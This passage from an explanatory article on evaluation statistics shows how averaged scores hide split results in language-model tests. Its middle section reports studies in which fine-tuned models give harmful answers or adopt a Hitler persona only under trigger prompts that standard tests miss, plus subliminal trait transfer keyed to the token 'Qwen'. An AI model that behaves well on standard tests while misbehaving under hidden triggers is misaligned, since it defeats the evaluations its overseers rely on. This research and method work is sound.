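A clustered standard error allows for the possibility that messages from the same setting succeed or fail together. If the ten organisations are a sample of many possible clients, the keyword model's clustered error is about 15 points, while the weak reader's stays near 1 point. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found clustered errors more than three times as large as ordinary ones in popular evaluations of Anthropic's models, and recommends reporting the number of clusters alongside the number of questions. A large difference between the clustered and ordinary errors is an easily computed warning that the average covers unlike cases, though it does not identify those cases.

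### How many messages does a setting need?

Even a model with the same true accuracy everywhere will score differently from one setting to the next, because each test uses a limited number of messages. For a true accuracy *p* and *n* independent messages, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For the weak reader with 200 messages, this is about 3.5 points. The keyword model's 47-point spread is more than 13 times as large, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

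Smaller gaps require more messages. Suppose the settings form two groups whose true accuracies differ by *d*, and the tester wants the two ranges of scores, each extending two standard errors either side of its centre, not to overlap. The gap must then be at least four standard errors. Since *p*(1 − *p*) is never more than 0.25, it is enough to have

*n* ≥ 4/*d*².

| Gap between the two groups | Messages needed per setting |
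|---|---|
| 96 points | 5 |
| 40 points | 25 |
| 20 points | 100 |
| 10 points | 400 |
| 5 points | 1,600 |

By this rule, 200 messages are enough to separate groups about 14 points apart. The top row is too optimistic, because the rule relies on an approximation that fails for very small samples. With five messages per setting, the weak reader would get every message wrong in at least one of the ten settings about 10% of the time. With ten messages per setting, this would happen about 0.1% of the time.

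Estimating accuracy takes more data than noticing a large split. *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?* (2025) tested a Llama 3.1 model in several languages, on 10 to 500 items per language, and found that accuracy began to settle between 250 and 500 items. At 250 items, the standard error is at most 3.2 percentage points.

The simple formula also breaks down near 0% and 100%, which is where a keyword model's scores lie. If a model gets none of 20 messages right, the estimated standard error is zero, as though the tester knew the true accuracy exactly. *CogniLoad* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning tasks, uses the *Wilson interval* instead. With *p̂* as the measured accuracy, its limits are

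(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√((*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) + *z*²/4*n*)/*n*)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.645 for a 90% interval. For none right out of 20, the interval runs from 0% to 12%. For four right out of 200, it runs from 0.9% to 4.4%, which rules out guessing by a wide margin.

### Histograms and worst-group accuracy

The simplest tool is a histogram of accuracy by setting, which divides the accuracy scale into ranges and counts the settings in each. Results are *bimodal* if they cluster around two separate values with few in between. The table below gives the counts for the models discussed so far, ignoring sampling error. It also adds a patchy reader, whose true accuracies in the ten settings are 72, 70, 69, 67, 66, 64, 61, 55, 43 and 29%.

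| Model | Mean | Standard deviation | Worst setting | Settings at 0–25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | 75–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword model, six shops | 59.6 | 47 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Keyword model, nine shops | 88.4 | 29 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Weak reader | 59.6 | 0 | 59.6 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Patchy reader | 59.6 | 13 | 29 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 |

With six shops and four tax offices, the keyword model's mean falls in a range where it has no results. The patchy reader's scores have a *long tail*, meaning that most are close together and the rest spread out below them without forming a second group. This suggests that some settings are harder than others, and gives less reason to look for a single cue.

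A separate problem arises when a tester compares two versions of a model, because gains in some settings can cancel losses in others. Suppose the old version scores 50, 52, 54 and so on up to 68% in ten settings, and the new version has the same ten scores in reverse order. Both versions average 59%, and their histograms are identical. Yet accuracy rose by 18 points in the first setting and fell by 18 in the last. To see this, the tester has to subtract the old score from the new one in each setting and plot the differences.

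*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy in the setting or group where the model does worst. For the keyword model it is 2% whether there are four tax offices or one, so changing the mix of offices does not hide the failure. Worst-group accuracy can also improve without much change in the average. *AGRO* (2022), a training method that looks for groups with many errors, raised it by an average of 25.5% over ordinary training without lowering overall accuracy. The tests included language models judging whether one sentence entails another.

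However, a minimum is sensitive to noise. The weak reader's true accuracy is the same in every setting, but the lowest of its ten measured scores would typically be about 54% with 200 messages per setting and about 43% with 20. The problem is worse with very small groups, and in most of the datasets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the minority groups used for choosing between models had only two examples each. The researchers warn that a long search can select a model that gets both right by luck. A model that guesses between two answers has a one-in-four chance of getting both right, and among 20 such models, at least one almost certainly will.

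Both tools also depend on how the tester divides the data. Suppose 60% of the messages in every organisation's mail are agreeing cases and 40% are conflicting ones. If the keyword model gets 98% of the agreeing cases right and 2% of the conflicting ones, it scores 59.6% in every setting. Its histogram looks like the weak reader's, and its worst setting is no worse than its average. A histogram without a split is therefore weak evidence against a spurious cue unless the settings differ in how often the cue agrees with the right answer.

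### Hartigan's dip test

Looking at a histogram is subjective, and its shape can change with the choice of ranges. Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, proposed a formal test of whether results have more than one peak. It starts with the cumulative curve *F*, which gives the share of settings that score at or below each accuracy *x*. It then finds the single-peaked distribution whose cumulative curve *G* comes closest, and measures the largest vertical distance that remains:

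dip = min over *G* of max over *x* of |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)|.

With six shops and four tax offices, the keyword model's curve jumps from 0 to 0.4 at an accuracy of 2%, and from 0.4 to 1 at 98%. A single-peaked distribution can jump only at its peak. If its peak is at 98%, its curve must rise gradually past 2%. It comes closest to the model's curve there by passing halfway up the jump, at 0.2, so the dip is 0.2. Mächler's *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations* gives the largest possible dip as 0.25, for an even split between two points.

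The test judges whether a dip is large by comparing it with the dips of random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution, in which every value is equally likely. The *p-value* is the share of those samples with a dip at least as large. In Mächler's example, quality ratings of 63 university statistics departments have a dip of 0.0595 and a p-value of 8.7%, so he sees too little evidence for a second peak. For ten settings, a dip of 0.2 is well above what uniform samples usually give.

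The dip test misses a collapse in accuracy at one setting out of ten. With nine shops and one tax office, the jump at 2% is only 0.1 high, so the dip is 0.05. That is also the smallest dip ten values can have, since the minimum for *n* values is 1/(2*n*). The test therefore gives the keyword model the same result as ten evenly spaced accuracies, even though one client is receiving almost entirely wrong answers. Adding messages would not help, because *n* is the number of settings. The software manual *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality* (Maechler and Ringach, 2025) points out that with three values or fewer, the dip always has its minimum value, so no test is possible.

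With more settings, the test works well on clear splits. In *Z-Dip*, Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025) ran it on simulated samples of 20 to 50 values. It detected 97% of the samples with two unequal groups and 99% of those with two equal groups, and raised a false alarm in only 0.3% of single-peaked samples. But the groups were at least eight standard deviations apart, which is about 28 percentage points with 200 messages per setting and accuracies near 60%. The test usually misses a harder split from Maechler and Ringach, in which two groups of 50 values are three standard deviations apart, or about 10 points.

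The expected dip shrinks as the sample grows, so raw dips from samples of different sizes are not comparable. *Z-Dip* therefore also proposes a standardised version, which subtracts the mean dip of uniform samples of the same size and divides by the standard deviation of those dips. A result above 1.85 counts as evidence of more than one peak. Di Martino and colleagues calibrated this threshold only for samples of 20 or more, because smaller ones gave unstable values, so it does not cover the ten-setting example. They also suggest averaging the score over random subsets of, say, 100 values when a sample is very large, because even a negligible second peak would otherwise become statistically significant.

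A study of animal ornaments, *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic mating displays* (2015), calls the ordinary dip test "excessively conservative and insensitive at small sample sizes". It replaces the test's uniform distribution with a single-peaked curve fitted to the data, which makes bimodality easier to detect in small samples. The new test still cannot detect one tax office among nine shops, because that sample has the minimum possible dip and every comparison sample has a dip at least as large.

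A tester who already suspects a cue can improve on the dip test by predicting which settings will fail. The tester can then use both which settings score low and the shape of the results. If the tester names the four tax offices before seeing any scores, the chance that exactly those four score lowest by luck is 1 in 210. With a single tax office the chance is 1 in 10, so the tester has to rely more on the size of the gap.

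### Other causes of a split

Two groups of scores are evidence that settings differ, but several faults other than a spurious cue can produce them.

- **Uneven difficulty.** The tax offices' messages might be longer, more technical or in a language the model barely knows. On a yes-or-no task with balanced labels, this explanation fits groups at 98% and 50% well, but not groups at 98% and 2%, since 2% is far below chance.
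- **Answer-format failures.** The prompt template for the tax offices might lead the model to write "The customer is unhappy" where the scoring program accepts only "yes" or "no". The program would then mark nearly every answer wrong, whatever the model had understood. Reading a few dozen raw answers is usually enough to discover this.
- **A preference for one label.** A model that always answers "complaint" scores 98% if 196 of a setting's 200 messages are complaints, and 2% if only four are. This reproduces the keyword model's scores exactly. If each setting has equal numbers of both labels, the same model scores 50% everywhere and the split disappears.
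- **Swapped labels.** If someone reversed the codes for "complaint" and "other" in the tax offices' data, a model that was right 98% of the time would appear to score 2%.

These causes can occur together, and predicting the failing settings in advance does not rule them out, because the tax offices may differ from the shops in all of these ways. Comparing agreeing and conflicting cases within one setting is more informative, with the same template and scoring program and equal numbers of both labels. If the model gets a tax office's few agreeing cases right and its conflicting cases wrong, a fault that affects the whole setting cannot explain the difference. But four agreeing cases out of 200 are too few for a firm conclusion, so the tester would have to collect or write more.

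### When the model with the best average does worst

Averages can also mislead a developer choosing between models. Suppose the alternative to the keyword model is a reader that scores 55% everywhere. With six shops and four tax offices, the keyword model has the higher average, 59.6%, even though it scores only 2% in the tax offices.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for this pattern in existing datasets. Earlier work had found that models with higher accuracy on data like their training data usually also have higher accuracy on data from a new source. Some researchers took this as a sign that harmful spurious cues are rare. The team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) suspected that the average over the new data was hiding exceptions, and developed a method called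 OODSelect to find them:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the original data and measure each one's accuracy on held-out examples from the same source.
2. Run all the models on the new data and record which examples each one gets right.
3. Search for a subset of the new data, of a chosen size, on which the models that did best on the original data tend to do worst.
4. Check the pattern on models that played no part in the search.

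In one test, 1,800 models had to tell whether chest X-rays showed an abnormal finding. Across all 71,433 scans from the new source, the correlation between the models' accuracy on the old data and on the new data was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. On a subset of 50,000 scans, it was −0.83. Random subsets of the same size kept a correlation of 0.85, so the smaller number of scans did not cause the reversal.

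The researchers also selected the scans that models most often got wrong, to check whether OODSelect was just finding hard cases. They report correlations near zero for such examples, but their detailed results show a correlation of −0.44 for the 7,500 hardest X-rays, compared with −0.98 for the OODSelect subset of that size. Difficulty may therefore explain part of the reversal, but probably not most of it.

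In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the data in a new setting. These percentages vary by dataset and come from the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. A correlation of −0.3 is a weak tendency across many models, so it makes Ghassemi's warning plausible but doesn't show that the top model came last on three-quarters of the X-rays.

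The cause of the reversals is also uncertain. OODSelect finds examples by their pattern of errors and does not identify a cue. In the X-ray data, a category of pleural conditions (affecting the lining around the lungs) was somewhat more common in the selected subset than in the full set, at 68% against 61%. The researchers think many of the features involved may be impossible for people to recognise. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the positive correlation is often a product of aggregation, but in the published abstract they say only that it "can be".

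Most of this evidence comes from images. Only one of the six datasets contains text, and its task is to classify online comments as toxic or not. There the correlation was 0.98 over all 52,823 comments and −0.96 on a subset of 25,000. The researchers trained 710 models for this one task, ranging from BERT to GPT-2, which are small by current standards. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared question-answering language models' scores on data from new sources with specific failures documented in earlier work. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, they dispute the assumption that such scores capture the failures a model may have in real use.

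## Where have averages hidden split results in language models?

An average score can cover many questions, prompts or training runs of the same model, and researchers have found hidden splits in all three kinds of average. Some splits are bimodal, and others are gains and losses that cancel out. Only some of the studies give evidence that a cue caused the split.

### Averages over questions

Models often read long stretches of irrelevant text, such as web pages or program logs, before they reach a question. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) tested how this affects accuracy by putting 10,000 tokens of meaningless text before benchmark questions. The researchers used random strings of three to eight letters and removed any that were common in English. Ideally, adding this text would not have changed the answers.

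The researchers used up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge, Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions, and SimpleQA is a set of questions about single facts. Each model answered every question 20 times without the extra text, and twice with each of ten meaningless texts. Each question therefore has its own accuracy with and without the extra text, so it can be treated as a setting.

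#### Instability and worst-tail degradation

Let *s*ᵢ₀ be the probability that a model answers question *i* correctly without extra text, and *s*ᵢⱼ the probability with text *j* in front. The change for that question is

Δᵢ = (*s*ᵢ₁ + … + *s*ᵢ₁₀)/10 − *s*ᵢ₀.

The ordinary comparison of two benchmark scores uses the mean of these changes, in which gains and losses cancel. *Instability* ignores their direction:

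Instability = mean over *i* of |Δᵢ|.

*Worst-tail degradation* is the average drop in accuracy on the 10% of questions where accuracy fell most. If a model's accuracy rose 20 points on half the questions and fell 20 points on the other half, its average change would be zero, but its instability and worst-tail degradation would both be 20 points.

Both measures would be above zero even if the extra text had no effect. Suppose a model always has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. Its accuracy on two samples of 20 answers would still differ by about 12.5 percentage points on average, and that difference would count towards instability. Choosing the worst tenth of the questions also tends to pick ones where the model was unlucky.

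To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments in which both conditions came from the answers without extra text. They calculated both measures for each simulation and subtracted the averages from the real results. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the measured instability was 4.6 points and the simulated average was 2.2, so nearly half of the apparent effect was noise and 2.4 points remained.

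As a further check, they used half of the answers to choose the worst tenth of the questions and the other half to measure the loss. These losses were mostly a little larger than the corrected ones, so the correction probably does not exaggerate the effect.

#### What the averages concealed

The table below lists some of the corrected results, in percentage points.

| Model and benchmark | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
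|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Grok 4.20, MMLU-Pro | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-5.5 was the most stable of the models that answered without reasoning first. Its average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks, and its instability was at most 4.9 points. On GPQA, Mistral Large 3 lost 3 points on average but more than 50 on the worst tenth of the questions, which was only 19 of the 190 usable ones.

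Instability is the sum of the gains and losses per question, while the average change is the gains minus the losses. Grok 4.20 on MMLU-Pro is a clear example of cancellation, with gains and losses of about 2.7 points each. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA has the largest instability, 13.6 points, but is a much weaker example because its average rose by 8.5 points, which anyone comparing the two averages would have noticed. Those two figures imply gains of about 11 points and losses of about 2.5. The gains and losses are approximate because the noise correction applies only to instability.

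Results on most questions hardly changed, and the rest form a long tail on each side, so the distribution is not bimodal either. The tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that worsened most together account for 88.3% of the total change.

Zhang and colleagues did not identify a cue that could explain the changes. Different models changed on different questions, and the average correlation between models was 0.00 on MMLU-Pro. Two halves of the same model's answers gave similar patterns, with an average correlation of 0.73, so noise does not explain the differences between models. The effect is therefore specific to each model, and a common flaw in the questions is unlikely to be the cause.

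Which questions were affected depended only partly on the kind of irrelevant text. The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 random tokens, web pages and earlier question-and-answer pairs, which tended to affect some of the same questions as the meaningless strings. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between types of text was 0.37. Accuracy changed more on questions where the model was already unsure, but its uncertainty did not predict whether accuracy would rise or fall. Irrelevant text may simply tip answers that were already close to changing, though the correlation with uncertainty (0.21) was too weak to explain most of the effect.

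Most models in the main test answered without writing out any reasoning, which may make the problem look worse than it is in ordinary use. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step reduced its worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro from 19.7 to 6.4 points. More reasoning also helped GPT-5.4 at first, but increasing it from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation further.

A model's average can also rise while its tail gets worse. Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, scored 58.5% on the older MMLU benchmark before its developers trained it to follow instructions and 78.5% afterwards, but its worst-tail degradation rose from 24.5 to 40.7 points. Here the researchers read the probability of the right option directly from the model and did not apply the noise correction.

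### Averages over prompts

The cause of a split between prompts is easier to find, because a researcher can change the wording around a question without changing the question. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) did this in *Conditional misalignment* with models that had learned harmful behaviour. Fine-tuning on insecure code can cause a model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, as in the tests of GRASP. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Dubiński and colleagues found that several common remedies stop the harmful answers on standard tests but not on prompts that resemble the training data.

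Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which all the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and the others were harmless. They then asked the model eight general questions, such as how to make money quickly, and a sea-themed version of each. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no harmful answers to the general questions. It gave harmful answers to 4.3% of requests for ways to make money in the maritime industry, and to 8.7% of messages from a user who was bored on a fishing trip.

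The matched questions are good evidence that the sea theme triggered the harmful answers. But the rates are low and come from three questions the researchers chose to display. Fine-tuning also didn't change the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so neither standard test would have revealed the problem.

"Refund" in the complaints example replaces the intended signal, whereas the fish theme determines when the model shows a bad habit it learned from bad training answers. Both features accompanied the training answers, and a test can miss either one if it rarely includes the cases where that feature causes trouble.

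#### Insecure code and the coding prompt

A second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful answers. The researchers tested the models with no *system prompt* (an instruction placed before the conversation) and with one that told the model to format its answer as a Python string. The questions still had nothing to do with programming.

Without the coding prompt, GPT-4o gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data. With the prompt, the rate was 22.3% for a model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one trained on 90%. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding rates with the prompt were 31.2% and 43.3%.

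An average over ordinary use could easily hide this. Suppose one question in 20 comes with the coding prompt. The GPT-4o model trained on 20% insecure code would then give harmful answers to between 1.1% and 1.5% of all questions. A developer might mistake that for a small, general fault, even though nearly all the harmful answers come on questions with that prompt.

The average rate of harmful answers over the eight questions was misleading too. With the coding prompt, it rose steadily as the share of insecure code in the training data increased. But on the question that offered the model a single wish, GPT-4o's rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. On other questions, harmful answers appeared abruptly once the share passed a threshold.

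The fall is probably not due to chance. The researchers trained six models instead of three at several of the shares, and the 95% confidence intervals for the highest and lowest points did not overlap. The breakdown shows a real difference between questions, but it does not show a separate cue for each one, and the researchers do not know why the questions behave differently.

#### When a few questions produce the whole effect

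Dubiński and colleagues also tried to repair GPT-4o after training it on insecure code, by fine-tuning it on another 10,000 answers that were helpful and harmless. With the coding prompt, the rate of harmful answers fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without the prompt. The test had 800 answers from each of three training runs, so the difference is roughly ten harmful answers versus one. Most of the harmful answers came from two of the eight questions.

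A *leave-one-out check* reveals this kind of concentration. The tester recalculates the average with each question left out in turn and looks for large changes. Suppose two of the eight questions produced all the harmful answers, in equal numbers, so that each had a rate of 1.64%. Leaving out either one would lower the average from 0.41% to 0.23%, while leaving out any of the other six would raise it to 0.47%. No single question would account for the whole effect, but the average would describe all eight poorly.

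The check only covers settings that the test included. In the original work on emergent misalignment, one group of models was trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Those models gave almost no harmful answers to the standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the test with a prompt that mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4.1 trained on the legitimate requests then gave harmful answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time, so the effect does not appear in every model.

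#### A prompt's wording or its meaning?

The clearest evidence of a surface cue comes from a study of inoculation prompting, a remedy that names an unwanted behaviour during training. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 3,000 harmless examples and 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. When a question had that format, models trained without inoculation identified themselves as Hitler in 31% of answers.

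The researchers then trained ten models with a system prompt about adopting an unexpected character when roleplaying. When tested without a system prompt, four never called themselves Hitler, and three more did so in at most 1% of answers. With the training prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%. The remedy had made the behaviour depend on the prompt, and much more frequent when that prompt was present.

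Prompts with similar wording also brought the behaviour back, including an instruction to be funny when roleplaying and an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character, which is the opposite of the training instruction. Following the meaning of either prompt would give a model no reason to call itself Hitler, so the models were probably responding to the shared words or form.

With the prompt about being funny, models from some training runs never called themselves Hitler, while models from others did so in up to 90% of answers. An average would hide this difference. After the researchers excluded one run in which inoculation had failed, nine remained, too few to establish whether the results are bimodal. A second inoculation prompt worked better, and only very similar wording brought the behaviour back. The researchers therefore present these experiments as examples of what can happen,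 not as a general pattern.

Training a model on data it generated itself can reduce the problem. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt describing this behaviour. With the same prompt at test time, it gave harmful answers to 21.6% of the general questions when another model had written the training answers, and to 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them. In the second case, prompts with similar wording or the opposite meaning no longer had any visible effect.

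None of these experiments shows how common such triggers are among ordinary prompts. The researchers chose some prompts that they expected to cause trouble and others for comparison, so a histogram of the results would partly reflect their choices. Even if it showed two clear groups, prompts in general might not fall into two groups.

#### Subliminal learning

*Subliminal learning* is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through training data that seems unrelated to the trait. In the usual experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes names the teacher's animal when asked for its favourite.

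Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that this effect usually disappears when the student's system prompt differs from the one used in training. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model whose default system prompt says that it is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. They trained students with that prompt, an empty one, or one that called the model ChatGPT, and tested each student with all three.

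The table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned a wolf when the teacher had a preference for wolves.

| System prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with empty prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.8 | 12.9 | 18.8 |
| Empty | 1.6 | 19.9 | 18.0 |
| ChatGPT | 0.9 | 13.0 | 97.9 |

The student trained as ChatGPT almost always mentions a wolf when tested as ChatGPT and almost never when tested as Qwen. Its average over the three tests is 37.3%, which is far from each individual result. Three prompts are too few to test meaningfully for two peaks.

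The right comparison is down each column, where the test prompt stays the same. Matching the training prompt to the test prompt adds about 20 points in the Qwen column, 7 in the empty column and 80 in the ChatGPT column. The first row seems to contradict the main finding, because the student trained with the Qwen prompt mentions wolves almost as often when tested with the ChatGPT prompt. But the ChatGPT prompt produces a rate of about 18% whether the student was trained with the Qwen prompt or the empty one.

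Nief and colleagues also located the part of the prompt that triggered the trait. They had fine-tuned the students with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, so they could switch the additional parameters on and off at individual tokens. Most of the students' preference for cats or eagles returned when they switched these parameters on only at the tokens for "Qwen", but it nearly disappeared when they switched them on only at all the other tokens. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between prompts and answers, because the researchers intervened on the model's computation.

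The name "Qwen" is an unusual cue because it appeared in every training example, so it could not help the student choose between numbers. A feature can therefore come to control a model's behaviour even if it never varies in the training data. Developers who use the same system prompt throughout training and testing would not notice this, because they would never see the model without that prompt.

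The findings have a limited scope. Subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate sizes of the additional parameter set and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model. They found none in Llama 3.1. They could not examine the commercial models in which earlier researchers had found strong effects, because OpenAI does not publish its fine-tuning procedure. Their scoring program counted only answers containing the animal's name, so it missed related answers such as "wolverine", which student models often gave when their teacher favored wolves.

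### Averages over training runs

Two training runs can use the same data and method but produce different models. The *training seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples. Researchers often report the result from one seed or the average over a few, which can hide large differences in what the models have learned.

#### One hundred copies of BERT

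McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same natural language inference data, changing only the order of the examples and the starting parameters of the final classifier. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on an ordinary test set. But on one of the thirty subcategories of HANS, the test set of sentence pairs with many shared words, their scores ranged from 4% to 76%.

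The largest differences were in the conflicting word-overlap cases, where accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% overall. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On the agreeing cases, where the second sentence follows from the first, average accuracy was between 83% and 100% in every subcategory.

This contrast is good evidence that many of the models used word overlap as a cue. Their results are spread over a wide range rather than forming two groups, so the models seem to have relied on the cue to different degrees.

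The ordinary test could not have revealed this, because any two models agreed on 93.1% of its examples on average, and two-thirds of the examples were so easy that all 100 models got them right. A developer who picked the model with the best ordinary score would have been choosing almost at random between models with very different weaknesses.

*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) measures reliance on word overlap as accuracy on agreeing cases minus accuracy on conflicting ones. A model that scores 98% and 5% has a reliance of 93 points, while one that scores 98% and 55% has a reliance of 43. On a balanced test, their averages would be 51.5% and 76.5%, and neither would show that most of the errors were on conflicting cases. Larger models and longer training reduced this reliance, but model size made no clear difference in Shaib and colleagues' experiments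 on sentence patterns.

#### Runs that learned different rules

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, reused the models from McCoy and colleagues to find out whether they had learned different rules. They compared two models by mixing their parameters. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of two models, a mixture is

θ = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂,

where α goes from 0 to 1. The researchers measured the loss of these mixtures on ordinary test data. If the loss stays low all the way from one model to the other, the two probably solve the task in a similar way. A rise in between, called a *barrier*, suggests that they do not.

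Barriers were low between models that did well on the conflicting word-overlap cases, and also between models that did badly on them. They were higher between a model that did well and one that did badly. A heatmap of the distances between all the models showed two clusters.

Models in the smaller cluster treated a sentence mostly as an unordered set of words. Those in the larger cluster took account of grammar, but they tended to predict that a sentence entails any complete grammatical part of itself. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains "the artist slept" but does not entail it. The models that look better on word overlap may therefore be relying on another spurious cue, and an average over all the runs combines two kinds of failure.

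The two clusters were not sharply separated in accuracy, as models in the larger cluster that were near the boundary behaved a little more like those in the smaller one. The clusters also differed in accuracy on ordinary test data, so they may differ in more than the rule their models learned. In a similar experiment on recognising duplicate questions, models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly part of it as training continued, so training such a model for longer is unlikely to make it switch to a better rule.

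Measuring the barriers requires only ordinary test data, so a developer without any conflicting cases could still discover that two runs had learned different things. The developer would need tests such as HANS to find out what each run had learned.

#### Two clusters without a spurious cue

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a much clearer split. Training a large model from scratch many times would have been too expensive, so they started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters. They replaced the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer with random numbers, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture, using different random numbers each time.

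When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most models scored close to 0%. At 10%, the models split into two clusters, one near 0% and the other at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher. Each question has four options, so a model would get 25% by guessing.

An average over the runs at 10% would describe neither cluster. The split also appeared in the models' loss on MMLU, which depends on the probability a model gives the right answer and can change gradually. The dip test, which compares results with the closest single-peaked distribution, gave a p-value below 0.001 for this loss. The two clusters are therefore not just a result of marking answers right or wrong.

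The models in the low cluster scored near 0% because they had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so they rarely gave a valid answer. A spurious cue did not cause these scores. Many models in the high cluster had learned the format but little else. Even a statistically clear split is therefore not evidence of a cue until someone has examined the models' answers.

Larger models needed less training on the format. Qwen2.5-1.5B, about three times as large, scored around or above chance in every run with 10% MMLU data, but showed the same kind of split with less.

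#### Two clusters with a surface rule

Zhao and colleagues also studied a case in which models could learn a surface rule. They trained small language models from scratch to turn English statements into questions. The grammatical rule moves the main auxiliary verb, so "The dog that can swim will bark" becomes "Will the dog that can swim bark?" A simpler rule based on word order moves the first auxiliary and produces "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Both rules gave the right result for every training example. They gave different results on the test data, so a model that always used the grammatical rule would score 100% and one that always used the word-order rule would score 0%.

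The training data also contained ordinary sentences, some of which favoured the grammatical rule and others the word-order rule. When 10% of these sentences favoured the grammatical rule, the 80 runs split into one group scoring 0% and another scoring between 80% and 100%. Raising the share to 100% did not remove the low group. A spurious cue is the most likely explanation because this experiment, unlike the MMLU one, was designed so that a score of 0% would indicate a particular surface rule.

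Model size affected how the scores were spread. When 90% of the sentences favoured the grammatical rule, models with three layers scored around 70%, because they did not apply either rule consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%. If seven in ten of the six-layer models had learned the grammatical rule, both sizes would have averaged 70%. That would be a typical score for a three-layer model, but for six-layer models it would only be the chance that a run learned the grammatical rule.

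#### How splits between runs distort comparisons of size

The same problem affects research on how abilities develop as models grow. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly at a certain size, and researchers disagree about whether these jumps are real or result from how they measure success. Zhao and colleagues suggest that chance differences between runs partly explain the jumps.

Researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the results split into a successful group and an unsuccessful one. As the models grew, the most common accuracy jumped suddenly, but the average rose more smoothly because the share of successful runs increased gradually. Someone who trained only one model of each size could see either a sudden jump or a steady rise, depending on the seeds.

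Average accuracy can fall even while successful models get better, because it also depends on the share of runs that succeed. In a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy fell as models grew within certain size ranges. The accuracy of the successful runs did not fall in those ranges, so the average fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded.

Medians can also hide split results. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained image models to judge whether two objects were the same and reported the median of five runs. Most runs of their best model scored nearly 100% on new kinds of object, but one did much worse. The median does not reflect that run, which the researchers mention in a footnote.

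Detecting rare failures also takes more runs than most studies have. If one run in five learns the wrong rule, there is a 51% chance that three runs will all look good, and a 33% chance that five will. It takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%. But developers usually deploy the model from only one run, so testing that model on cases where the right and wrong rules give different answers is more useful to them than knowing the average of the others.

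## What can heatmaps show about the cue a model uses?

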